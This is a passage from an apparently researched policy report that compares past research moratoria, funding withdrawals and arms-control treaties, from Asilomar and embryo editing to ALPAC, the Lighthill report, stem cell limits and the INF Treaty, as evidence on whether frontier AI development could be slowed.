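There is some direct evidence of compliance. A month after the letter appeared, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent the signatories a 16-page reply pledging to stop type 1 experiments he was already doing. No breach of the seven-month halt is well known, although historians have studied the period closely and many scientists resented the letter.

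An episode from before the halt suggests some caution. In the early 1970s, Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, persuaded the agency to share certain hybrid viruses only with researchers who promised in writing to take precautions. Fredrickson notes that some of them broke the promise.

The other episode is the insulin project at UCSF, where Axel Ullrich, a young researcher, used a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified, thinking that approval was enough. Yi writes that the laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February 1977 and kept working with the clones before destroying them. Rumours of the breach led the university to investigate, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) did not report it until October. The team published a result obtained with a different, certified plasmid. It had finished that experiment within three weeks of the certification, and some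 colleagues doubted that it had done the work as described. A participant observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists in the race "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Compliance with the 1974 halt was probably very high, but no one can know whether it was universal. A breach in a publicly funded laboratory stayed out of the newspapers for months in 1977, so a small forbidden experiment in 1974 could have stayed hidden for good.

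Nobody measured how the halt affected the pace of research. It delayed two classes of experiment by at most seven months, unless researchers abandoned some altogether, and did not restrict the rest of molecular biology. The later rules probably caused longer delays, because work with animal and human genes required high-containment laboratories, which were scarce.

### Why it held

Few people could do the experiments, and the inventors of the method had signed the letter. Most of the others belonged to a community small enough for its leading members to meet in one conference centre. Scientists also earned their reputations by publishing, so anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have had to keep it secret or admit to the breach.

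The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States, as well as some European laboratories, and could withdraw its money. It had no rules to enforce during the first seven months, but researchers who depended on its grants had good reason to observe the moratorium.

The halt was also short and narrow, and it was clear how it would end. A laboratory that waited lost a few months on one line of work and could do other experiments in the meantime. Other countries took part instead of using the halt to get ahead. Britain set up its own working party, which reported in January 1975. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) stress the European Molecular Biology Organization's role in guidelines on both sides of the ocean. There is no sign that the deferred experiments moved abroad.

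Fear of outside regulation also made an agreement at Asilomar in February 1975 more likely, although no law enforced the halt. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and suggested that the US secretary of labor might gain authority over their work. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. Berg likewise writes that the participants did not want others to set the rules.

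Commercial money was scarce, but in November 1974, four months into the halt, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in the names of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. The letter didn't forbid this, but some colleagues were uneasy that Stanford was seeking a patent while its scientists told everyone else to go slow. Berg feared that publicity about the application would derail the discussion of safety.

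### When companies arrived

Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind the company, because the original version applied only to research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Other federal agencies later adopted the guidelines for the work they funded, but proposals in Congress to extend them to private industry never became law.

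The guidelines did not bind Genentech, but they influenced how it made insulin. They required a P4 laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene. Boyer did not want to work in one, and he had seen what a breach could do to a project. The guidelines addressed the danger that unknown fragments of animal or viral DNA might slip into bacteria, and a gene built from chemicals contains no such fragments. Genentech therefore paid chemists at a Californian hospital to build the gene that way. One of them, Arthur Riggs, later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

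Genentech used an artificial gene to produce a human hormone in bacteria in 1977 and followed with human insulin in September 1978, a few months before the NIH relaxed its rules. Yi argues that without Asilomar another team might have won the race. Walter Gilbert, who was based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had moved part of his insulin work to a P4 laboratory in Britain, where containment was equally strict. For insulin, the restraint seems to have steered the research more than it slowed it. It helped determine which method succeeded and who profited.

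Companies continued to follow rules that did not bind them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 1988 that biosafety committees in private as well as public organisations had generally complied with the NIH guidelines, though by then the guidelines had become much easier to follow. The Cambridge city council was less trusting of companies. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reports that the council revived its review board to examine commercial manufacture. When the council extended its rules the next year, one councillor argued that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

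### The questions Asilomar left out

Critics have long objected that the scientists reduced a large public question to one about laboratory safety. David Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of the technique. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and the control of research, but did not invite him. In an open letter, the activist group Science for the People called for the halt to continue until the public had a say. The letter circulated in the hall without formal discussion.

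Berg answers that these possibilities were still far off, while the experiments were about to happen. He has a point, and a wider agenda might well have prevented any agreement in three and a half days. But the narrow agenda left a possible hazard as the only stated reason for restraint, so the restraint lost its justification as soon as the hazard looked small. An objection to redesigning people would still have applied after laboratories became safer.

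### Edited embryos and He Jiankui

Debate over that excluded subject returned after 2012, when the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it cheap to cut DNA at a chosen point. If doctors edit an embryo and start a pregnancy with it, the child can pass the change on to later generations. *Trust in Science* points out that some of the scientists behind the 1974 letter took part in the new debate and presented Asilomar as its starting point.

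In December 2015, the US national academies, Britain's Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences held a summit in Washington, which Baltimore chaired. Its closing statement called it "irresponsible to proceed" with any clinical use of germline editing until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. Unlike the 1974 letter, the statement did not set a meeting at which the restraint would end. It also did not name anyone who could decide that a consensus existed.

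In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 to protect them from HIV, which doctors could already do by safer methods. A third child from an edited embryo was born the following year. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none warned the public.

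He Jiankui's colleagues condemned him almost unanimously, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. The court had to use that charge because China had guidelines against implanting edited embryos but no specific criminal law, though it has since made the practice a crime.

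In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself, provided it first gave public notice and debated the matter. Research on embryos that nobody implants would have stayed legal. No formal international moratorium followed, but many countries already had their own laws or guidelines. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in *The CRISPR Journal* in 2020 that, of 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. In the United States, a budget clause that Congress has renewed every year since 2015 stops the drug regulator from considering trials of heritable editing.

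He Jiankui's experiment shows that a professional norm cannot prevent every violation. It would support the argument that competition makes restraint impossible only if it had pushed others to follow, and it did not. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called such work premature. By late 2025, seven years after He Jiankui's announcement in Hong Kong, nobody had credibly reported another birth from an edited embryo. He Jiankui had gained no prize or market that a rival needed to match, and his prison sentence was a warning to anyone tempted to follow him.

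The norm may only partly explain why researchers have held back, since they had little to gain from going ahead. Editing embryos remains unreliable, because it can make unintended changes or alter only some of the cells, and couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos screened instead.

Investors are now testing the restraint on embryo editing. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, set out to develop embryo editing to prevent disease. Preventive raised about $30 million, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. The start-ups have not shown that they can produce a healthy edited child, but the field now includes people who lose money if the restraint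 lasts, which it did not in 2018.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Many of the molecules of life can take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and living things use only one of the two. Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, would consist of the opposite forms. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise them and that few natural predators could eat them, so they might spread through people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had been working towards creating mirror bacteria and gave it up.

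The 2024 paper "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that building a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade, so researchers gave up little by heeding its call not to build one, and their compliance showed little about whether a moratorium can hold. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, researchers argued about which earlier steps to restrict. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs, and a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would help to produce them, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. The call was still voluntary at the end of 2025. It does show that researchers can object before anyone has a product to defend, and they did so at an earlier stage than Berg or the critics of embryo editing.

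### Actors, money and visibility in AI

The number of actors is less of an obstacle to halting AI development than people often assume. About 150 scientists from thirteen countries attended Asilomar, whereas only a few companies train the most capable AI systems. Smaller developers would matter more the longer a halt lasted, since they could catch up while the leaders waited.

The cases differ much more in their commercial stakes. Genentech began its insulin project with $100,000 of venture capital. In September 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars from their planned stock market listings. According to the article, "Scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely hold back." "Rarely" is fair, since Genentech worked around the guidelines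 instead of defying them. But it had a legal route to the same product, and a halt to frontier training would offer no equivalent. Berg doubted in 2004 that his model would work for disputes where economic self-interest had already taken hold.

Violations of an AI moratorium would also be harder to detect. A biologist in 1974 had to publish a forbidden experiment to get any credit for it, and He Jiankui announced his own. An AI company can benefit from a model it never shows to anyone by using it to write code and design the next model. METR learned of Anthropic's three unreleased models only because it was working inside the company at the time.

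## Research money withdrawn from early AI and from stem cells

The biologists who halted their experiments in 1974 did so by agreement, though many also depended on a single funder. A funder can slow research without anyone's agreement by declining to pay for it. The US government in the 1960s and the British government in the 1970s cut funding for early AI research because they doubted it would produce anything useful. In 2001 the US government limited its funding for human embryonic stem cell research on moral grounds, and economists later estimated how much this reduced American scientists' research.

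### Machine translation in the United States

Translating Russian into English was one of the first jobs researchers hoped to give computers. By the early 1960s, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded this work for about a decade. In April 1964, the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three agencies. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it.

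The committee's report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), accepted two reasons for funding the research: scientific interest and a clear promise of practical benefit. Since the agencies had mostly wanted practical benefits, the committee judged machine translation on that basis. It found that no computer had yet produced useful translations of general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, a large project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

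Samples from four machine translation systems were painful to read. One system translated "guinea pigs" in an article on space biology as "maritime piglets", and two gave "onion/bow" in a list of plants because Russian uses the same word for both. In a test with physics texts, readers of uncorrected machine translations were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. The committee also saw little need for machine translation. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 in an average month.

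The committee wanted to redirect the research more than end it. It recommended spending on computer aids for human translators and on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Pierce suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics. The agencies acted only on the discouraging part of the committee's advice. Long-term spending on computational linguistics fell, according to Slocum (1985), who worked in the field.

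ALPAC counted $19.8 million of federal spending on machine translation up to 1965: $11.9 million from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, puts the figure for American research nearer $12 million to $13 million, because the total included conferences, a British group and probably a good deal of computer equipment. *A Survey of Machine Translation* (Slocum, 1985) reports that only three government-funded projects remained by 1973 and none by late 1975.

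### Whether the ALPAC report caused the decline

Some of the decline came before the report. The University of Washington and the University of Michigan had ended their projects in 1962, and Georgetown received no money after 1963. Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, wrote that the sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years. Hutchins (2014) likewise describes the committee as a response to the sponsors' worries about slow progress.

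The decline appears less even in the committee's own figures. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $560,000 in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964, when a large translation system came into full operation, and dropped to $680,000 in 1965. But the NSF grants the committee lists total about $650,000 for 1961 and $1.5 million for 1964. At least one large sponsor was still increasing its support when the committee first met, although some of that money paid for linguistics with little connection to translation.

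Poor results would probably have held the field back even if the money had continued. The director of the Georgetown project told Nelson that "freely usable machine translation" would arrive within four to five years, perhaps sooner, but it did not. In France, a group at Grenoble kept going from 1961 to 1971 and translated 400,000 words of Russian mathematics and physics, but found that its central method discarded information that a good translation needed. Foreign projects are imperfect evidence of what continued funding would have achieved, however, because, according to Slocum, the report led to cancellations in other countries too.

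The report's main effect seems to have been to prolong the decline. After 1966 the whole field had a bad reputation, so a sponsor disappointed in one project was less likely to fund a better one. Hutchins writes that researchers kept quiet about their interest in machine translation, and he estimates that the US government provided no substantial funding for about twenty years. Private money did not replace it at first. Two experts, from IBM and Bunker-Ramo, told the committee that they would not advise their companies to offer a translation service.

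American agencies continued to use machine translation while research on it shrank. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used the Georgetown system until at least 1979, because they found a quick, bad translation more useful than a good one that arrived late. Peter Toma, who had worked on that system, founded a company and developed another system, SYSTRAN, which the US Air Force began using in 1970. By 1985 the Japanese and European governments were heavily subsidising research on machine translation, and the US government was paying for none. The American cut had therefore shifted the balance of research abroad.

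### The Lighthill report in Britain

In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluid flow, for an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and writing to researchers. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council gave several AI scientists the chance to criticise his conclusions. It published his survey with replies in 1973.

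Lighthill (1972), in *Artificial Intelligence*, divided the field into three kinds of work:

- advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products
- computer models of the brain and nervous system
- building robots, which for Lighthill included programs that played games or answered questions about a small imaginary world

He argued that automation and brain research each had a clear purpose and some successes, but had more in common with engineering and biology, respectively, than with each other. Only the work on robots connected them. If that work had no good justification, AI was not a single field and did not need support as one. He thought the robot work had made the least progress of the three, since its programs coped only with artificial settings such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks. Larger problems led to what he called the combinatorial explosion,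 in which the number of possibilities grows so fast that extra computer power hardly helps.

AI researchers disagreed about how to answer Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely accepted his conclusions. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh agreed that AI was mainly valuable for what it could explain about human thought, but objected that Lighthill cared too much about the brain's hardware and too little about its software. Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh's robot research, considered Lighthill unqualified and complained that he had consulted too few experts abroad. Eleven American researchers wrote to Flowers in May 1973 to defend the field.

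John McCarthy of Stanford University, one of the founders of AI, raised the most fundamental objection. He regarded AI as a basic science of how any system, human or machine, can solve problems and achieve goals. Such a science could make progress without automating a factory or modelling a brain, so Lighthill's categories left out what most AI researchers thought they were doing. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy also pointed out that Lighthill named many researchers but cited no specific papers.

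Edinburgh's robotics programme suffered most. Its robot Freddy could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, but the programme did not get the money to develop it further. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Russell and Norvig, states that the British government ended support for AI in all but two universities. Lighthill denied that he had done such damage. In a 1982 letter quoted in Agar's *What is science for?* (2020), he claimed that the changes after his report "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

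Lighthill had every reason to see it that way, but Edinburgh did remain productive in other parts of AI. David Warren completed an efficient version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, there in 1977. Edinburgh's researchers had also been quarrelling before the report, and Lighthill blamed those quarrels for the departure of Longuet-Higgins and another leading scientist.

The council may also have had doubts before Lighthill began, since Agar found in the archives that it had steered the supposedly independent report early on. If so, the report gave the council a public justification for a decision it was already leaning towards. Disappointment with the results was real, and Lighthill found it among AI researchers too. But grant applications were rising when he started work, so British researchers had not given up on the subject. The council's unwillingness to fund them must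 explain a good part of the slowdown.

The British government restrained public funding for AI for about ten years, until it began to think that AI might work and that Japan might have it first. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI, based on the kind of logic programming that researchers in Edinburgh had helped to develop. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a five-year plan for computing research worth about £350 million, of which the government provided about £200 million. AI was one of the programme's main subjects, under the less controversial name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

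British and American officials withdrew money from early AI research that they did not believe in. Cutting a programme that appears to be failing saves money and gives rivals little to exploit. Withholding funds from research that looks successful, as the US government did with stem cells, is much harder.

### A measured case: embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any type of cell in the body, so doctors hope to use them to repair damaged tissue. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. Scientists grow them in self-renewing cultures called lines, and starting a new line normally destroys an embryo.

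On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed. The government at first counted more than sixty, but only about twenty became available to researchers. Work on newer lines remained legal with private or state money. A laboratory that also did federally funded work had to keep the equipment and staff for each separate, which was expensive.

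Washington had not paid for any research on these cells before 2001, so the policy introduced federal funding and limited it at the same time. The NIH spent about $10 million on the field in 2002 and about $40 million in 2005. The policy's effect is therefore best judged against the research Americans would have done if federal money had come without the limit.

Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated that comparison in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), published in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*. They measured follow-on research by counting the later papers that cited the important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, and they separated citing papers by American authors from those by authors elsewhere. They used papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that biologists had also discovered in the late 1990s, as a comparison group. That field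 was just as exciting, but it was not politically controversial and no president had limited its funding.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that after 2001, follow-on research on RNA interference tripled in the United States while follow-on research on stem cells only doubled, and that both fields grew equally fast abroad. American stem cell research would then be a third below its expected level because of something specific to that field in the United States. Comparing countries controls for general changes in the popularity of stem cells, and comparing fields controls for general changes in American biology. The remaining gap can be attributed to the policy, provided nothing else affected American stem cell research alone at the same time.

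Furman, Murray and Stern found that American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. Scientists at elite American institutions and those with foreign co-authors drove the recovery. Elite institutions could find other money more easily than less wealthy universities could. At Harvard, for instance, Douglas Melton created 17 new cell lines with private support and offered them to other scientists in 2004.

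This is strong evidence that a funder can slow research even when the research is legal, promising and open to rivals. But the estimate is for follow-on papers, and a missing paper may matter a great deal or not at all for an eventual treatment. The comparison with other countries may also exaggerate the American loss. If foreign laboratories expanded because American ones were held back, the gap would grow by more than the research Americans gave up.

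### Where stem cell research went

Some of the work did move abroad. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell scientist, left the University of California, San Francisco in 2001 for Cambridge in England, where the rules were clearer and public money was available. Aaron Levine, a policy researcher, reported in *Cell Stem Cell* in 2008 that the United States was producing fewer papers on human embryonic stem cells than its strength in similar fields would suggest, while Britain, Israel, China, Singapore and Australia were producing more.

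Other work stayed in the country but found new funding. In November 2004 Californian voters approved Proposition 71, which allowed the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years. That was about $300 million a year, more than seven times what the NIH was then spending on human embryonic stem cells, though the state's programme also covered other kinds. Levine and colleagues reported in 2015 that California and Connecticut, which had a smaller programme, produced more embryonic stem cell research than expected.

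California's money cannot explain why American research began to recover, because lawsuits delayed most of it and the state made its first research grants only in 2007. Private donors and foreign partners must have mattered more in the early years, though the state's programme probably sustained the recovery later. President Barack Obama removed the 2001 limit in March 2009, but most of the limit's measurable effect had disappeared years earlier.

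The restraint still slowed research, even though some of the work moved elsewhere. New laboratories, donors and state agencies took time to organise, and for about two years American scientists did much less of this work than they otherwise would have. The effect on research worldwide was probably smaller than in America, and both effects weakened while the policy was still in force.

### The pause on virus experiments

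On 17 October 2014, the US government again withheld research money, this time for safety. It stopped new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread through the air among mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. The government also asked scientists who already had public or private funding for it to stop voluntarily.

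The pause did not cover routine testing of natural viruses. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project urgently necessary for public health or national security. According to *Nature*, the NIH stopped 21 projects and later let ten of them continue. Eight projects on influenza and three on MERS remained on hold.

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services began requiring that the risks and benefits of each such proposal be reviewed before funding. The rules had some force abroad because Ron Fouchier's influenza laboratory in Rotterdam relied partly on American grants, but they did not bind anyone who worked without US money. Eleven projects are too few for a statistical comparison like the one Furman, Murray and Stern made. The pause shows at least that a government can stop selected experiments for three years and restart them under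 new rules when it pays for the research and knows which laboratories are doing it.

### Public and private money for AI

American agencies could halt machine translation research in the 1960s because they were paying for almost all of it. Public money is now a very small part of spending on AI. Stanford University's *AI Index* put US civilian agencies' AI research budget at about $1.8 billion in 2023, excluding military research. The NSF says it invests more than $700 million a year in AI, and the European Commission has set itself a target of about €1 billion a year.

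Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The total is now probably higher, because in July 2026 *Fortune* reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205 billion. Even the earlier total is more than the American civilian research budget for 2023.

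The comparison exaggerates the difference in research spending, because some capital spending pays for data centres that serve customers rather than train new models, and some has nothing to do with AI. Even if only a tenth of it supported AI research, that would still be about forty times the 2023 budget. A government that withdrew all its AI research grants would hardly affect the next training run at a leading company.

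Such a withdrawal would mostly harm universities, which do much of the research that companies have little reason to pay for. It might also push academics into the companies whose pace the government wanted to slow. Public money has more influence over three things that the frontier depends on less directly:

- **People.** Grants pay for many of the doctorates that AI companies recruit from. Cutting them would reduce the supply of new researchers, but only after several years, and companies could hire from abroad or use AI systems for more of the work.
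- **Academic compute.** Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 advanced AI chips, while the largest companies have hundreds of thousands. A government can decide which projects run on its own machines and under what safety conditions. It cannot use them to limit what companies do on theirs.
- **Safety research.** Much less money goes into making AI safe than into making it more capable, so public funds can make up a large share. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has had a budget of about £66 million a year, which is significant in this field and trivial beside a data centre.

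Of the three, safety research offers the best chance of affecting pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes firms more willing to slow down. Governments could therefore help slow frontier AI development by funding safety research, whereas ALPAC's sponsors and the Bush administration withheld money. The effect depends on whether firms see a serious danger and whether safety researchers can turn extra money into results.

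Investors now have the power over AI that government agencies once had over machine translation. If they came to doubt that larger models would pay for themselves, they could slow work on the most advanced systems within a year or two, as disappointed sponsors slowed machine translation in the 1960s. But they would be responding to poor expected returns, which may not coincide with signs of danger. The stem cell case also suggests that withholding government money would not easily stop private investors from funding research that still looked profitable.

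## Treaties between rivals on nuclear and biological weapons

A government that loses faith in a technology can cut its own funding but not a rival's. The argument that nobody can risk slowing down is therefore strongest when the technology might decide a war and an enemy has it or is close to having it. The United States and the Soviet Union were in that position with nuclear weapons for more than forty years.

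### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed a plan to eliminate them worldwide. A government committee had drafted the first version, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical adviser. Under the plan, as Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, an international authority would control all uranium and thorium mining, oversee nuclear research and production, license peaceful uses and inspect for secret bomb projects. The committee concentrated on uranium because nobody could make a bomb without it, however much they knew, and because people thought the ore was rare.

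President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he added automatic punishment for violations, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only after the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy their bombs first and then set up controls.

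Either order of inspection and disarmament would have left one side exposed. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have admitted inspectors and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have disarmed with no way of checking whether the Soviet Union was continuing its secret bomb project.

The UN's atomic energy commission adopted the Baruch Plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *international control* calls it a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

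Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They write that the US administration had given up hope by mid-1946. The historian David Holloway examined Stalin's cables for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but Holloway doubts that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

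Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. This recollection fits two explanations. Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever Truman did, in which case better inspections would have made no difference. Or he may have wanted one because Truman was keeping his, in which case the two were in an assurance game and a credible way of disarming in step might have helped.

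The plan would have run into trouble even if Stalin had agreed. By the 1950s uranium had proved much more common than expected, and no authority could have controlled every mine.

### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Later treaties required much less of the leading powers. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the air, underwater and in space. They left underground tests legal because instruments could not reliably distinguish small ones from earthquakes, and the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil while the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The banned tests were easy to detect from abroad, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

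More than 90 governments had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 12 September, according to Kennedy (1963) in *The President's News Conference*. France and China refused to sign and later tested weapons in the atmosphere. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, but they did so underground. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow either country's nuclear program.

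American officials also hoped the treaty would slow countries trying to build their first bomb. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told the Senate that testing underground would make a first bomb slower and more expensive to develop. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, quotes intelligence analysts who doubted that the extra cost would deter anyone. The CIA expected the treaty to be a political deterrent, though not for China, France or Israel.

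The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt directly with the spread of nuclear weapons. It recognised as nuclear states the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty set no deadline.

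The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty are keeping their promise not to build nuclear weapons. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors compare the records with their own measurements. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. These checks work well at declared sites but are much less effective at detecting a secret plant that uses undeclared material. A member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

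### Fewer nuclear states than forecast

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President John F. Kennedy feared there might be ten by 1970 and 15, 20 or 25 at some point in the 1970s, according to Gard's *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (2012). Today there are nine: the five that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Many experts credit the treaty for keeping the number this low, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *50 Years Later* (2018).

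The comparison makes the treaty look more effective than it probably was. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban, and Time's version of his remark in *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* includes the words "unless we are successful". His figures also came from a secret study by McNamara, which dealt largely with which countries could build a bomb. McNamara thought that eight more might have one by 1973, but only two did, China and Israel. The study also rated how much each country wanted a bomb, and those ratings have proved more accurate.

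| Country | Motivation, as McNamara rated it in 1963 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China | High | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Moderate to high | Built bombs by the late 1960s without admitting it |
| Egypt | Moderate to high | No bomb |
| West Germany | Moderate | No bomb |
| India | Low, but dependent on China | Tested a device in 1974 |
| Japan | Very low, but dependent on China | No bomb |
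| Sweden | Unclear | Gave up its programme |
| Australia | Low | No bomb |

Several of these countries had little desire for a bomb five years before the treaty existed, partly because of alliances and cost. The United States had promised to defend West Germany and Japan, and McNamara's study noted that the Soviet Union prohibited its allies from building nuclear weapons. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, attributes the early end of the Swedish and Swiss programmes to cost, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

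Suppliers could also refuse to help. The Soviet Union and China both turned down Egypt's requests for nuclear arms. After India used supposedly peaceful facilities to make its 1974 nuclear device, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to abandon their programmes. Such pressure worked better on allies than on rivals. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union rejected a joint attack and the United States decided to let China's programme go ahead.

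In 1985, US intelligence analysts reviewed the forecasts and concluded that nuclear weapons had spread more slowly than forecast mainly because governments had weaker incentives to build a bomb than people had assumed, and because building one had become more costly and less rewarding. They also credited the treaty and the controls around it, especially since both superpowers supported them. Nobody can cleanly separate these causes. Inspections reassured governments that their neighbours were not building a bomb, and the treaty gave the great powers a rule to enforce.

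Maas, writing in Verfassungsblog, estimates that states began or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa went furthest, dismantling six finished bombs. Many states that could have had nuclear weapons therefore did without them, even though others had them, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has given them up.

### How inspectors checked the 1987 missile treaty

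The United States and the Soviet Union did sometimes destroy weapons of their own, and let each other watch. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each country's own officials inspected the other, in several steps:

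1. **Declaration.** Each side listed its missiles and launchers and said where they were.
2. **First count.** In July and August 1988, inspectors visited the declared sites and compared what they found with the lists.
3. **Destruction.** Inspectors watched as crews burned, blew up or launched the missiles and cut up the launchers. The owner could first remove the nuclear warhead and keep it, because the treaty counted missiles and not warheads.
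4. **Short-notice visits.** Each side could make 20 a year at first, and fewer later. The team named the site only after it had landed, and the hosts then had nine hours to take it there.
5. **Factory gates.** American inspectors lived beside a factory at Votkinsk that made a legal long-range missile. Its first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so they measured large loads as they left and could X-ray them. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah.
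6. **Satellites.** Neither side could interfere with the other's satellites. On request, the Soviet Union had to open the roofs of its long-range missile shelters and leave the launchers in view for twelve hours.

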